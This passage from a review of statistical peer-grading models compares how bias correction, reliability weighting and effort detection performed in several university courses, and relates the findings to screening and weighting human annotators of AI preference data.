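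In PG3, a student's own score and reliability as a grader each affect the estimate of the other. Giving grades close to the estimated true scores makes a student look reliable, which slightly raises the estimate for the student's own submission. Piech and colleagues see this as a justified incentive to grade carefully. Raman and Joachims object that rewarding good grading through the grader's own mark is inappropriate for group work or outside reviewers.

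### What each part of the model gained

To measure errors, Piech and colleagues needed some submissions with a known grade. The course organisers had set aside three to five submissions per assignment, and every student graded at least one of them without knowing it was special. Each received about 160 grades on average, and Piech and colleagues treated the mean as the true grade. Volunteer staff had graded the same submissions but disagreed among themselves, and Piech and colleagues judged that the students' mean followed the grading criteria more consistently.

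For each of these submissions, they estimated every grader's bias and reliability from all the other grades. They then drew four of the submission's grades at random, estimated its score from them and compared the result with the truth, repeating the draw 3,000 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Method | First course | Second course |
|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
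| PG1 with equal reliabilities (bias correction only) | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| PG1 | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| PG2 | 5.40 | 4.75 |
| PG3 | 5.30 | 4.73 |

In the first course, 95% of PG3's estimates were within 10 points of the truth, compared with 81% for the median. In the second course, the shares were 97% and 88%. PG3's worst error was also smaller than the median's, at 30 points instead of 43 in the first course and 26 instead of 36 in the second.

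Bias correction alone accounts for 2.53 points of the 2.65-point reduction in error in the first course (95%) and for 94% of the reduction in the second. Adding individual reliabilities then reduced the error by only 0.02 and 0.03 points. A fifth grade for each submission would have reduced it far more, to 4.19 in the first course and 4.36 in the second.

Piech and colleagues were surprised that reliability mattered so little and tested PG1 on artificial grades that followed its assumptions exactly. Even then, individual reliabilities made a notable difference only when students graded more than about ten submissions each, because a variance is hard to estimate from a few observations. Even with known true scores and normal noise, a variance estimate from five grades would have a standard error of about 71% of the variance itself. This falls to 47% with ten grades and to 19% with 57, as in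 Hamburg. Piech and colleagues attribute PG3's lead over the more flexible PG1 to the fact that PG3 needs only two constants for the whole class. An annotator who labels hundreds of response pairs judges far more than ten items, although one choice between two responses carries less information than a score.

Treating each person's reliability as fixed is also a simplification. Students who rushed through a submission gave noisy and slightly inflated grades. In most assignments, grades were most accurate when the grader spent around 20 minutes, and less accurate when the grader took much longer, perhaps because they were struggling to understand the work. Accuracy also varied with the quality of the work. It was highest for the best and worst submissions and lowest for those one standard deviation below the mean.

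The model can also be used to identify which submissions need more graders. After two rounds of grading, it estimated at least a 90% chance of being within 10 points of the true score for 15% of the submissions. After five rounds, only about half the submissions reached that level. These probabilities were, if anything, too low, so a course could safely move graders from submissions that had reached it to those that hadn't.

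### The Hamburg course

The Hamburg course covered algorithms and data structures and had 219 active students. They worked in 79 groups of up to three and handed in solutions to 19 exercises during one semester. Many exercises required a proof or an algorithm for a given problem. After each deadline, the instructor published a sample solution with grading criteria and common mistakes. Students then graded their own group's submission and, in most exercises, two random submissions from other groups. Each submission received about six peer grades and three self-grades, and each student gave about 57 grades in total. One of six teaching assistants also graded each submission, and these staff grades were treated as the true grades.

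Sajjadi and colleagues fitted one version of PG1 to each exercise separately. They fitted a second to all exercises together, giving each student a single bias and reliability for the semester. On artificial data, the second version was as accurate with four grades per submission as the plain mean was with nine. On the real grades, neither version beat the mean, whether the input was peer grades, self-grades or both.

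Using some of the staff grades did not help either. Sajjadi and colleagues tried one method that used them to measure and subtract each student's bias, and another that added them to the model as very reliable grades. The first method reduced the error on exercises that students had graded very badly but made the results worse on exercises that most students had graded well.

They then looked for the cause. A shortage of data is unlikely, since 57 grades per student is far above the threshold in the Coursera simulations. They also considered the shape of the score distribution, because real scores were often skewed or had two peaks where some groups had solved only half of an exercise. The model still beat the mean on artificial data with skewed scores and with a fifth of the graders marking at random. Changing the priors made little difference. Very few real students seemed to grade at random,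 and the model should have detected those who did.

The staff grades could also have been too noisy to reveal an improvement. Only one assistant graded each submission, so Sajjadi and colleagues could not measure directly how well the assistants agreed, but the assistants' average grades differed much less than the students' did. In simulations, they added noise to the true scores before calculating errors, and the model still had lower error than the mean when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise was independent of the students' errors, so the simulations cover careless assistants but not mistakes that many students share.

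Two other explanations have better support. One is that Hamburg's students had little bias to correct, whereas bias correction had produced nearly all of the Coursera gain. Few biases in Hamburg exceeded 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, while more than half the students gave grades that scattered around their classmates' mean with a standard deviation of at least 0.14. For comparison, a student who gave every submission 0.72 would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22.

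The more serious problem was that many graders missed the same error. The assistant gave a number of submissions zero points, while students gave them moderate or high grades. When Sajjadi and colleagues read these submissions, they typically found a wrong solution whose flaw many of the students had overlooked. It is impossible to distinguish such a submission from a correct one using the student grades alone. Like the Auckland rule, the model gives less weight to a student who notices the flaw, because that student disagrees with the other graders.

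Sajjadi and colleagues also split the exercises by how hard they were to grade, and the model did not beat the plain mean on either kind. On the easy ones, the mean already averaged out most individual errors, which left little to improve. On the difficult ones, most of the error came from submissions that many students had graded completely wrong.

### Good students as graders

PG3 assumes that students who do well on an assignment also grade it well. In the Coursera data, grading accuracy rose with the student's own grade, but the very best students were less accurate than very good ones. Stronger students also gave lower grades, and the best students marked down the worst submissions most.

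In Hamburg, students' homework marks had a correlation of only −0.10 with their average grading error after bias correction, so the marks accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. One likely reason is that students handed in homework in groups, so a weak student could have a high mark. Marks on the final exam, which students took alone, had a correlation of −0.28 with grading error and accounted for about 8% of the variation. Sajjadi and colleagues tried using exam grades as reliabilities and also multiplying the estimated reliabilities by them. Both changes made the model marginally better, but neither gave a significant improvement over the plain mean.

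Students' own results were more clearly linked to their grading accuracy in a course on computational complexity, where the work was individual. *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016) reports a field experiment in which 136 students ranked exam answers, and those with better exam results made visibly fewer ranking errors. But in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2025) found no clear link in two other courses, where PG3 also predicted peer grades less well than a model that estimates each grader's reliability freely.

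Hamburg students with better homework tended to give lower grades (correlation −0.22). Sajjadi and colleagues believe that these students found more of the mistakes, rather than applying stricter standards. If so, subtracting their "bias" removes correct information, and in the Hamburg data this correction made the grades less accurate. PG1 cannot avoid this problem, because a student who regularly notices mistakes that others miss produces the same pattern of grades as a harsh grader.

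### Rankings instead of scores

Preference labels are comparisons, which cancel a rater's constant bias, so they can't benefit from bias correction, the main source of the Coursera gain. The closest classroom test of whether reliability weighting still helps is Hamburg's work with rankings. Sajjadi and colleagues ran the comparison-based methods of Raman and Joachims, including the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability multiplier for each grader. For most exercises they converted students' numeric grades into rankings, but for two they asked students to rank five submissions from worst to best without grading them.

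With reliabilities switched off and only peer grades as input, all the ranking methods did clearly worse than the plain mean of the numeric grades. The gap narrowed when self-grades were added, and also on two exercises where each student graded five submissions instead of two, because both changes gave the methods more comparisons. A student who grades two submissions provides one comparison, or three with a self-grade, and a student who grades five provides ten.

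Including the reliabilities raised the ranking error by 0.01 to 0.03 in most exercises, so one to three more pairs out of every hundred came out in the wrong order. Sajjadi and colleagues call this curious but do not explain it. They report the results separately for each exercise. If they also fitted the models separately, most students' reliabilities depended on one comparison, or three if the self-grade is included. An estimate from one comparison mostly reflects whether the student agreed with the others. Using it gives votes that support the current order more weight than votes against it, even when that order is wrong.

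In their simulations each grader had ranked about six submissions, or 15 comparisons. Even then, estimated reliabilities helped only when a fifth of the graders answered at random. Sajjadi and colleagues point out that many small scoring errors don't affect a ranking, because a grader can misjudge two scores and still put them in the right order. Reliability weights therefore have less to correct in rankings than in scores. The Hamburg result is a reason for caution about estimating reliability from very few comparisons, but it is weaker evidence about annotators who each label hundreds of pairs.

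On the two exercises that students ranked directly, the most basic method, Borda count, matched the more complicated models on one and beat them on the other. Borda count gives a submission one point for every submission that a grader placed below it and adds up the points. All the methods did rather badly, and many students admitted making less effort because a quick ranking was easier than a set of grades. Two exercises are not much evidence, and they may have been hard to grade in any format. But annotators can also choose between two responses after a glance, and the resulting label looks the same as a careful one.

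Shah, Bradley and colleagues (2013) report results more favourable to comparisons in *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs*. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the areas of circles and people's ages from photographs. Some workers entered numbers and others picked the larger circle or the older person. Direct comparisons of age were wrong 12.9% of the time, while comparisons derived from the numbers were wrong 17.5% of the time. For circles the figures were 6.5% and 13.5%. Most of the Hamburg rankings came from numbers, so they may understate how well students could have compared the same submissions directly, although checking a proof takes longer than the few seconds needed to judge a circle.

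Shah and colleagues also built a comparison version of PG3. It is a Bradley–Terry model in which a grader's reliability rises in a straight line with the estimated quality of the grader's own work:

P(grader prefers A) = σ((a × grader's own score + b) × (score of A − score of B)).

They tested it on 1,879 students from a third run of the Coursera course, turning 7,242 numeric grades into 16,310 comparisons. The model learned from three quarters of the grades and predicted the comparisons in the remaining quarter. It was wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 24.1% for the median of the numeric grades. Reliabilities therefore improved a comparison model here, but only enough to match the median. The test again treated the students' own judgments as the truth, so a model that learned a mistake most classmates shared would have scored well.

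### How truth and baseline affect the result

The two courses differ in many respects besides the result.

| | Coursera | Hamburg |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Website design | Algorithms and proofs |
| Peer grades per submission | 4 | About 6 |
| Grades per student | About 9 | About 57 |
| Truth | Mean of about 160 students' grades | One teaching assistant's grade |
| Baseline | Median of four grades | Mean of all grades |
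| Submissions in the test | 3 to 5 per assignment | All |

The baseline matters because PG1 differs from the Coursera median in more than bias correction. It averages the corrected grades instead of taking their median, and its prior pulls the result towards a typical score. If errors are normal, replacing the median of four grades with their mean would lower an error of 7.95 points to about 7.3. If true scores also had a standard deviation of 10 points, pulling each mean towards the class average by the best amount would lower the error further, to about 5.9. That is close to the 5.42 that Piech and colleagues credit to bias correction. They do not report the spread of true scores, so bias correction's share of the improvement is unknown and could be well below 95%.

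In *Improving Peer Assessment with Graph Neural Networks*, Namanloo, Thorpe and Salehi-Abari (2022) later tested the choice of baseline directly by comparing several methods on the numeric grades from four Hamburg assignments. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error against the staff grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the method uses only peer grades.

| Method | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 | Assignment 4 |
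|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.199 | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Mean | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| PG1 | 0.192 | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
| CrowdGrader | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| Graph network | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.182 |

Namanloo and colleagues repeated the comparison with self-grades included, which makes eight tests. PG1 beat the median in seven of them but the mean in only two. A researcher who used Coursera's baseline, the median, would have reported a success in Hamburg too, though a modest one. Where PG1 beat the median, it reduced the error by 4% to 10%, compared with 32% in the first Coursera course. PG1 may not have been at its best, since Namanloo and colleagues kept the original paper's settings and averaged the grades of students in the same group. They did tune CrowdGrader's algorithm, which beat the mean in six of the eight tests, usually by a small margin.

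Their own method, the graph network, learns from who graded what and from staff grades for a fifth of the submissions. It beat the mean in all eight tests, by 2% to 14%. A much simpler correction might have done as well. Students' grades in the four assignments averaged 0.05 to 0.09 above the staff grades. Subtracting that average gap from every peer mean would lower the mean's errors in the table to roughly 0.174, 0.164, 0.180 and 0.177, slightly below the network's. The size of the gap can't be known without staff grades, so Sajjadi and colleagues also compared the order of submissions, which a constant gap does not affect. They found no improvement there either.

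The choice of what counts as the true grade probably matters more than the choice of baseline. When the true grade is the average of 160 students' grades, it includes any error that all the students make. Piech and colleagues noticed that students tended to grade towards the middle, inflating weak work and marking down strong work. Their test would not detect this error, because the 160 grades have the same tendency. It measures only how individual students differ from the average, which corrections for bias and reliability can reduce.

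When peer grades are compared with staff grades, errors that students share count in full. A rough calculation shows how little weighting could have improved the Hamburg grades. Suppose individual errors had a standard deviation between 0.14 and 0.2, and each submission had five peer grades, about the average in the data that Namanloo and colleagues used. Averaging would then reduce the individual part of the error to between 0.06 and 0.09. The total error of the mean against staff grades was about 0.19. Because independent errors add up as squares, removing every individual error would only reduce the total to between 0.17 and 0.18. The rest consists of mistakes that students shared and mistakes by the assistants, and weighting students by their agreement with each other cannot remove it.

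The subject matter may also explain part of the contrast. Sajjadi and colleagues suggest that peer grading models could work better where grading is a matter of taste than where it depends on understanding. Graders of website designs may differ mainly in generosity, which a model can correct, while graders of proofs differ in whether they see the flaw. Preference labels include both kinds of judgment, since one pair of responses may differ in tone and another in whether a calculation is right. The Coursera results don't show how much of the contrast is due to the subject, because Piech and colleagues' error table includes neither a plain mean nor a comparison with the staff grades.

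## Detecting low effort in four university classes

When graders are weighted by agreement, a student who gives every essay the class average without reading it can look reliable. In *Better Peer Grading Through Bayesian Inference*, Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) extended PG1 to detect such students. They fitted the extended model to four offerings of a University of British Columbia course on the social effects of computing between 2018 and 2021. About 120 students in each offering wrote 11 weekly essays, and four or five classmates graded each essay from 0 to 5 on structure, evidence, subject matter and English.

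Teaching assistants also graded 474 to 644 essays per offering, roughly a third to a half of the total. They mostly chose essays that had suspiciously high grades, graders who disagreed, or graders with a poor record. These classes therefore relied on staff far more than a large online course could.

### Why the class average is a safe guess

Suppose true scores vary around a class average of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an honest grader's noise has a standard deviation of 1. The honest grader's average squared distance from the true score is 1. A lazy grader who always gives 4 has an average squared distance of 0.8², or 0.64. Inverse-variance weighting would therefore give the lazy grader 1.56 times the honest grader's weight, although a constant 4 doesn't show which essays are good. In practice, an agreement weight measures distance from other graders' scores instead of the true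 score. If the other graders' errors are independent, they add the same amount to both distances, so the lazy grader still gets more weight.

The trick works only when the essays vary less in quality than honest graders vary in their opinions. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the lazy grader's squared distance would be 2.25, and the honest grader would get the larger weight.

Rewarding students for agreement makes the problem worse. A well-designed reward can make honest grading the best choice for each student if everybody else grades honestly. But if everybody else gives the same grade without reading, doing the same is also a good choice. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes the software used in the course and cites a finding that rewards for agreement increase the number of staff checks needed to keep graders honest. Students who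 all give the same grade agree perfectly, so on unchecked essays they earn more than honest graders, who sometimes disagree. The penalty from staff checks has to outweigh this advantage. The software therefore leaves rewards for agreement off by default.

### A separate probability of effort

PG1 has one explanation for every grade, which is the true score plus bias plus noise. Zarkoob and colleagues add a second:

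- effort probability of grader v ~ Beta(α, β), a distribution between 0 and 1
- for each essay, v makes an effort with that probability
- grade with effort ~ Normal(true score + bias of v, 1 / reliability of v)
- grade without effort ~ Normal(class average, 1/τ) in 95% of cases, and any value from 0 to 5 in the other 5%

The last 5% covers students who enter arbitrary grades. A student's decision whether to make an effort applies to all four parts of an essay's grade, and the model assumes that this decision doesn't depend on the essay.

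To judge whether a grader made an effort, the model compares how well the two explanations fit:

odds of effort = [effort probability × likelihood of the grades with effort] / [(1 − effort probability) × likelihood of the grades without effort].

The table applies this formula to a grader who makes an effort 80% of the time and has no bias. The class average is 4, and both normal distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

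| Score the essay deserves on each part | Score the grader gives | Probability of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 3 | 97% |
| 3 | 4 | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1% |

Grading an average essay correctly provides almost no evidence of effort, because a lazy grader would give the same score. The evidence comes from unusually good or bad essays. A student who gives all of those a 4 gets a low effort probability, even if they agree closely with their classmates overall.

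Nobody knows the true scores, so Zarkoob and colleagues estimate all the unknowns together by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown given the current values of the others. Each round draws whether each grade was made with effort and leaves out the low-effort grades when updating true scores, biases and reliabilities. A grade with a 37% probability of effort therefore counts in about 37% of the rounds. The draws also show how uncertain each estimate is, which became important when the course began to use the estimates.

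The model's effort estimate partly reflects how well a student can judge essays. A student who reads every essay carefully but cannot tell a weak one from a strong one will also give grades near the average, and the model will assign that student a low probability of effort. This hardly matters for setting weights, since that student's grades are as uninformative as those of a student who makes little effort. It matters more if the estimate affects the student's own mark.

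The model also accounts for rounding by assuming that a grader has an exact score in mind and reports the nearest whole number, so a reported 4 means anything from 3.5 to 4.5. Two graders who think 3.6 and 4.4 both report 4 and seem to agree perfectly, while two who think 3.4 and 3.6 report 3 and 4 and seem to be a whole point apart. If the model ignored rounding, graders could look more or less reliable than they are.

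### Removing one part at a time

Zarkoob and colleagues compared versions of the model by how well they predicted peer grades that had been left out of the fitting.

| Change to the model | Effect on its predictions |
|---|---|
| No bias terms | Clearly worse in all four classes |
| No rounding step | Significantly worse in all four classes |
| No effort probability | Significantly worse in the first two classes |
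| Reliability linked to the grader's own grades | Significantly worse in two classes, no significant difference in two |

The effort probability may have mattered less in the later classes because the teachers had done more by then to discourage lazy grading. Removing either the effort probability or the rounding step changed students' grades by an average of 0.05 to 0.15 points on the 5-point scale, and rarely by more than 1 point.

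The link to graders' own grades comes from PG5, a model that Mi and Yeung (2015), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Boosting Cardinal and Ordinal Peer Grading in MOOCs*, developed with data from a Coursera course. PG3 calculates a grader's reliability directly from the grader's own score, while PG5 allows it to vary around that score:

- reliability of v ~ Normal(true score of v's own submission, 1/β)
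- grade that v gives u ~ Normal(true score of u + bias of v, λ / reliability of v)

Good writers are then often, but not always, good graders. Mi and Yeung reported more accurate grades than with earlier models.

Zarkoob and colleagues found a flaw in PG5 that arises when students write several essays. If reliability depends on the average of a student's scores, a high score on one essay makes low scores on the others more likely for any given reliability. But students who do well on one essay tend to do well on the rest. The researchers therefore made a student's scores depend on the student's reliability instead, but this version still failed to improve the predictions.

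Students' writing and grading abilities were probably somewhat related. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024), a later paper with the same title as the software report, compared the best and worst fifths of graders in four offerings of the course. In three of them, the best graders also had higher marks on the final essay. But each student graded about 50 to 60 essays, so the model could estimate reliability from those grades without using the student's own work. This is encouraging for weighting hired annotators, who have no work of their own to assess.

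Staff had graded too few typical essays for their grades to serve as a standard, so Zarkoob and colleagues tested how well each version of the model predicted peer grades instead of how accurately it graded essays. The test therefore misses mistakes that most students share, like those in Hamburg. It also compares versions of the model only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them produces better grades than a plain mean.

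### More grades per grader or more graders per essay

To measure accuracy, Zarkoob and colleagues simulated courses in which they knew the true scores. In the standard set-up, 120 students each handed in one essay and graded four in each of ten weeks. Three teaching assistants graded a quarter of the essays. The simulated grades followed the model's assumptions, so the results show what the model can achieve in favourable conditions.

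They first varied the length of the course, which changes how many essays each student grades but not how many grades each essay gets. The rank correlation between estimated and true reliability rose from 0.6 after one week to 0.9 after eight, but the estimated essay scores hardly improved.

They then kept each student's workload the same and added more students to grade the same essays. The average error fell from 0.52 points with one grader per essay to 0.41 with four, and to below 0.2 with 32. A typical teaching assistant in the simulation had an average error of 0.48. Adding graders barely improved the reliability estimates.

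With only four grades, most of the error comes from noise in the grades, which knowing the graders' reliabilities doesn't remove, though it allows better weights. Suppose four graders have reliabilities of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The plain average of their grades has a standard error of 0.54 points. The best possible weights, which require knowing the reliabilities perfectly, reduce this to 0.50. Adding four more graders with the same mix of reliabilities and keeping the plain average reduces it to 0.38.

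With four times as many grades, the average error drops from 0.52 to 0.41. If one grader's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, that noise alone would cause an average error of about 0.80. The model does better than this partly because its prior pulls single grades towards typical scores. The prior helps less once there are several grades, so adding grades reduces the error less than it would without the prior.

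Preference datasets often contain many labels per annotator but few annotators per pair. They resemble the simulated course after many weeks, when the model could identify reliable graders but could do little to correct the score of a single essay. But a reward model learns from many pairs, so the label for each pair doesn't have to be correct.

Effort was harder to estimate than reliability. The rank correlation between estimated and true effort probabilities was 0.3 after one week and rose to only about 0.7. Lazy graders in the simulation chose grades that were hard to tell from honest ones, and many honest grades equal the class average on a coarse scale. Effort estimates also became much worse when the model's assumption about how closely lazy grades cluster around the average was wrong. Zarkoob and colleagues recommend basing this assumption on what staff see in their checks. They also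 suggest using other signs of effort, such as grading time and typing speed.

### Using the estimates in class

The course used staff checks long before the model. *Mechanical TA* (Wright and Thornton, 2015) describes the course's offerings from 2011 to 2013. All students started as supervised graders. A teaching assistant graded the same essays and marked the students' reviews, and only the assistant's grade counted. Students who reviewed well enough became independent, and the median of their grades for an essay was binding unless its author appealed. Supervised students graded only each other's essays, which limited how many essays the staff had to read.

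Assistants still checked a random sample of the independent graders' essays and every essay with a mark of 80% or more. Without the second rule, a student could have saved work by giving everyone a high grade, and no author would have had a reason to appeal. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) gives theoretical support for this approach, showing that staff need to do less work if the chance of a check depends on the grades that students report.

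From 2013, students could also practise on calibration essays from earlier years, which several assistants had graded and agreed on. Students saw the staff's grades right after entering their own. The later software scores each attempt by subtracting the square of every error from 10, so two errors of 1 point leave a score of 8 and one error of 2 points leaves 6. By default, students become independent once their last five reviews total at least 35 points.

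Wright and Thornton report that students improved by about 4% with each calibration essay, but the gap between students' and staff's grades shrank by only 0.085 points per essay, or 0.4% of the 20-point scale. Even this may overstate the learning, because Wright and Thornton lined up each student's attempts by the date of promotion, and students earned promotion by doing well on recent attempts. Results just before promotion would therefore be good even if nobody had improved.

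In the last two of the four offerings that Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown analysed, the course used the model's estimates while teaching was under way. They multiply a student's effort probability by the student's reliability to get a "dependability" score, which has several uses:

- **Supervision.** The system starts by assuming that every student is a poor grader. Each week it places students in the supervised group if a pessimistic estimate of their dependability is below a threshold. Extra calibration essays provide the evidence a student needs to leave the group.
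- **Staff checks.** Assistants can look first at essays with uncertain scores or doubtful graders.
- **Marks for grading.** Students receive marks based on the average estimate of their dependability. Zarkoob and colleagues describe an earlier version that used an optimistic estimate, so that students didn't lose marks just because the model had little information about them.
- **Essay grades.** Each peer grade gets a weight proportional to the grader's dependability, and the weight can be zero.

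When the model estimates that all of an essay's graders were too generous, its grade for the essay can be lower than every grade they gave. Students found such results confusing and unfair, so Zarkoob and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the graders' grades, adjusting the weights slightly to bring it as close as possible to the model's grade. On the data from the four classes, this would have changed only 3% to 6% of the grades.

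After the course introduced the model, students' average rating of the fairness of their grades rose from 2.7 to 3.25 out of 5. Students' dependability also rose during the course, by as much as 36% in autumn 2022. The fairness ratings compare different years without a control group, and the dependability figures come from the model itself, so neither is strong evidence that the model improved grading.

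### Hidden papers with known grades

Students who compete for grades may also mark classmates down to improve their own rank. Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath proposed a mechanism to address this in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (2018) and developed it further in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2024). In their survey of 549 students at an Indian technical institute, 49% expected classmates to mark others down for this reason.

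The mechanism uses gold items. Staff grade a small number of papers first, and half of the papers each student receives come from this set. The student doesn't know which ones. The mechanism then calculates

- bias = average of (student's grade − staff grade) on the hidden papers
- reliability = (number of hidden papers − 1) / sum of squared errors after removing the bias.

Suppose the staff gave two hidden papers a 6 and a 9, and a student gives them a 5 and a 7. The student's bias is −1.5. The remaining errors are +0.5 and −0.5, so the reliability is 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the student gives another paper a 6, the mechanism corrects this to 7.5 before averaging it with the other graders' corrected grades and a prior expectation.

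This average weights each grader by the square root of their reliability. In the earlier example of two graders with noise of 5 and 10 points, the better grader counts twice as much as the other instead of four times as much, and the standard error rises only from about 4.5 to 4.7 points.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept this small loss because competitive students might otherwise benefit from grading badly. They assume that students appeal grades that are too low and keep quiet about grades that are too high. Noisy grading then raises classmates' final grades on average, which a competitive grader wants to avoid. But under inverse-variance weights, a very noisy grader has so little influence that adding more noise can reduce these gains. With square-root weights, the size of a grader's weighted error stays the same however noisy the grader is, while the total weight falls, so more noise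 always increases classmates' gains.

Students also earn marks for how much they improve the accuracy of a grade:

grading mark = α × (accuracy with the student's grade − accuracy without it),

where accuracy can be minus the squared error. If a paper deserves an 8 and would get a 6 without a student's grade but 7.5 with it, the student earns α × (−0.25 + 4) = 3.75α. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that under their assumptions a student gains nothing from bias and always gains from being more precise, whatever the other graders do. The proof requires that students care at least as much about their own total as about everyone else's combined. It also treats precision as free, although a further result deals with graders for whom it is costly.

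Students on an introductory computing course tested the mechanism by grading quiz answers in three rounds. One group of 27 used the plain median, and another group of 42 used the mechanism. Both groups earned money according to their rank. Grades showed little bias in the first two rounds, but in the third, students in both groups marked classmates down by about 15% to 17% of the available points. In that round, the median gave the wrong grade to 4 of 27 answers, compared with 1 of 42 for the mechanism.

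The mechanism corrected the bias but did not discourage it. Chakraborty and colleagues also took the median group's grades, treated two of each student's five papers as hidden papers and subtracted the estimated biases. The median of these corrected grades had no errors left on average. Unsurprisingly, adding reliability weights did not improve the grades further, since two papers are far too few to estimate a student's reliability. Students also worked under supervision in a computer lab, so they had little opportunity to be careless. Preference labels do not need the bias correction that worked here.

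The mechanism fails if students can recognise the hidden papers and grade only those honestly. Chakraborty and colleagues found no sign of this in the experiment, although their evidence was weak (p = 0.09). The risk grows when staff reuse the same papers, so the researchers suggest using artificial papers with known mistakes, which staff could write in large numbers. A student might also mark down only good papers, because weak classmates are no threat, so the researchers propose hiding both good and bad papers and estimating a separate bias for each.

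## How hired raters are screened, tested and paid

Companies and research groups find annotators on freelance sites such as Upwork, on marketplaces for small tasks such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or through vendors such as Scale AI. The annotators submit no work of their own, which rules out PeerRank and PG3. Back-evaluation is also impossible, because the responses come from AI systems, which don't rate the reviews they get.

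Unlike students who grade their classmates, annotators also aren't ranked against the work they rate, so they normally can't gain by marking it down. There is therefore less need to guard against deliberate bias, except from annotators who care how the finished AI system behaves. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such annotators can steer the trained model by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who mildly prefers one kind of answer can choose it every time, and the model will learn a stronger preference than the person has.

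Annotators work for money instead of marks, which can weaken their incentive to read carefully. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic used about 30 regular workers. Those on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed amount per task, which the paper notes encouraged quicker conversations. They usually supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons. But unlike a teacher, who has to keep every student, an employer can stop hiring a careless annotator and discard their labels.

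Hired raters often make many more judgments each than students do in a classroom, which makes their reliability easier to estimate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 labels a week as an illustrative workload, but actual datasets vary widely. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the public preference dataset MultiPref has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs from 227 annotators, or about 184 labels per person. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with about 40,000 pairs, three to five labels per pair and more than 6,400 annotators. That is only about 20 to 30 labels per person, fewer than the 57 grades that each Hamburg student gave.

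### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT annotators

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how they chose about 40 contractors for it from a larger pool. Candidates had to

- flag sensitive text, which the researchers had also labelled
- rank several responses to the same prompt, which the researchers had also ranked
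- write their own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- say for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. The 75% cutoff is close to the rate at which researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other (73% of comparisons), although that was a different task.

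The contractors chosen through screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors to see whether people who had produced no training data would also like the model. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce unusually high agreement. It may still have worked as intended, since its main aim was to find people who notice harmful content and are sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

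Every contractor who passed the screening then counted equally. The contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the reward model learned from all the pairs in each ranking using the standard loss, which doesn't account for who did the ranking. If the contractors had split the about 33,000 training prompts equally and ranked each prompt once, each would have produced around 830 rankings, which would have been plenty for estimating individual reliabilities.

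It is less clear whether weighting the contractors' labels would have helped. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small gap suggests that the groups were fairly interchangeable, although a group average can hide a few poor annotators.

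Selection gives each rater a weight of 0 or 1. Suppose a cutoff admits a rater who is right 80% of the time and rejects one who is right 70% of the time. Their log-odds weights would be 1.39 and 0.85, so the rejected rater's vote is worth 61% as much as the other's. Discarding labels the rejected rater has already produced wastes information. But if that rater has not started work, the company can spend the same money on more labels from the better one, so selection is reasonable when good candidates are easy to find.

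Selection also avoids relying on very uncertain weights. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers labelling 1,000 two-choice items after each had answered ten gold items. A weighted vote among fewer than ten selected workers was more accurate than one using the whole budget. But the simulated workers were right only 53% of the time on average, so the gain would probably be smaller in a group that had already passed a test.

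Selecting people who agree with researchers also affects whose preferences the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) likewise interprets the screening as treating annotators as an extension of the designers' judgment. Agreement with the designers is the right test for that purpose, but if the annotators are supposed to represent users, this test can exclude people simply because their tastes differ from the researchers'.

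### Screening and overlap in recent datasets

HelpSteer3-Preference chose annotators by their credentials. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science responses, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge responses in languages other than English. They compared two responses on a six-point scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no neutral option, and wrote a short justification.

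Wang and colleagues then kept the three labels for each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than 2 points. Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2. The filter keeps the last three, whose average of 1.67 rounds to a published label of 2, meaning that the second response is better. It discards the labels of the two annotators who preferred the first response, one of them strongly. This weights labels by their agreement within a single pair, regardless of how reliable those two annotators were on other pairs.

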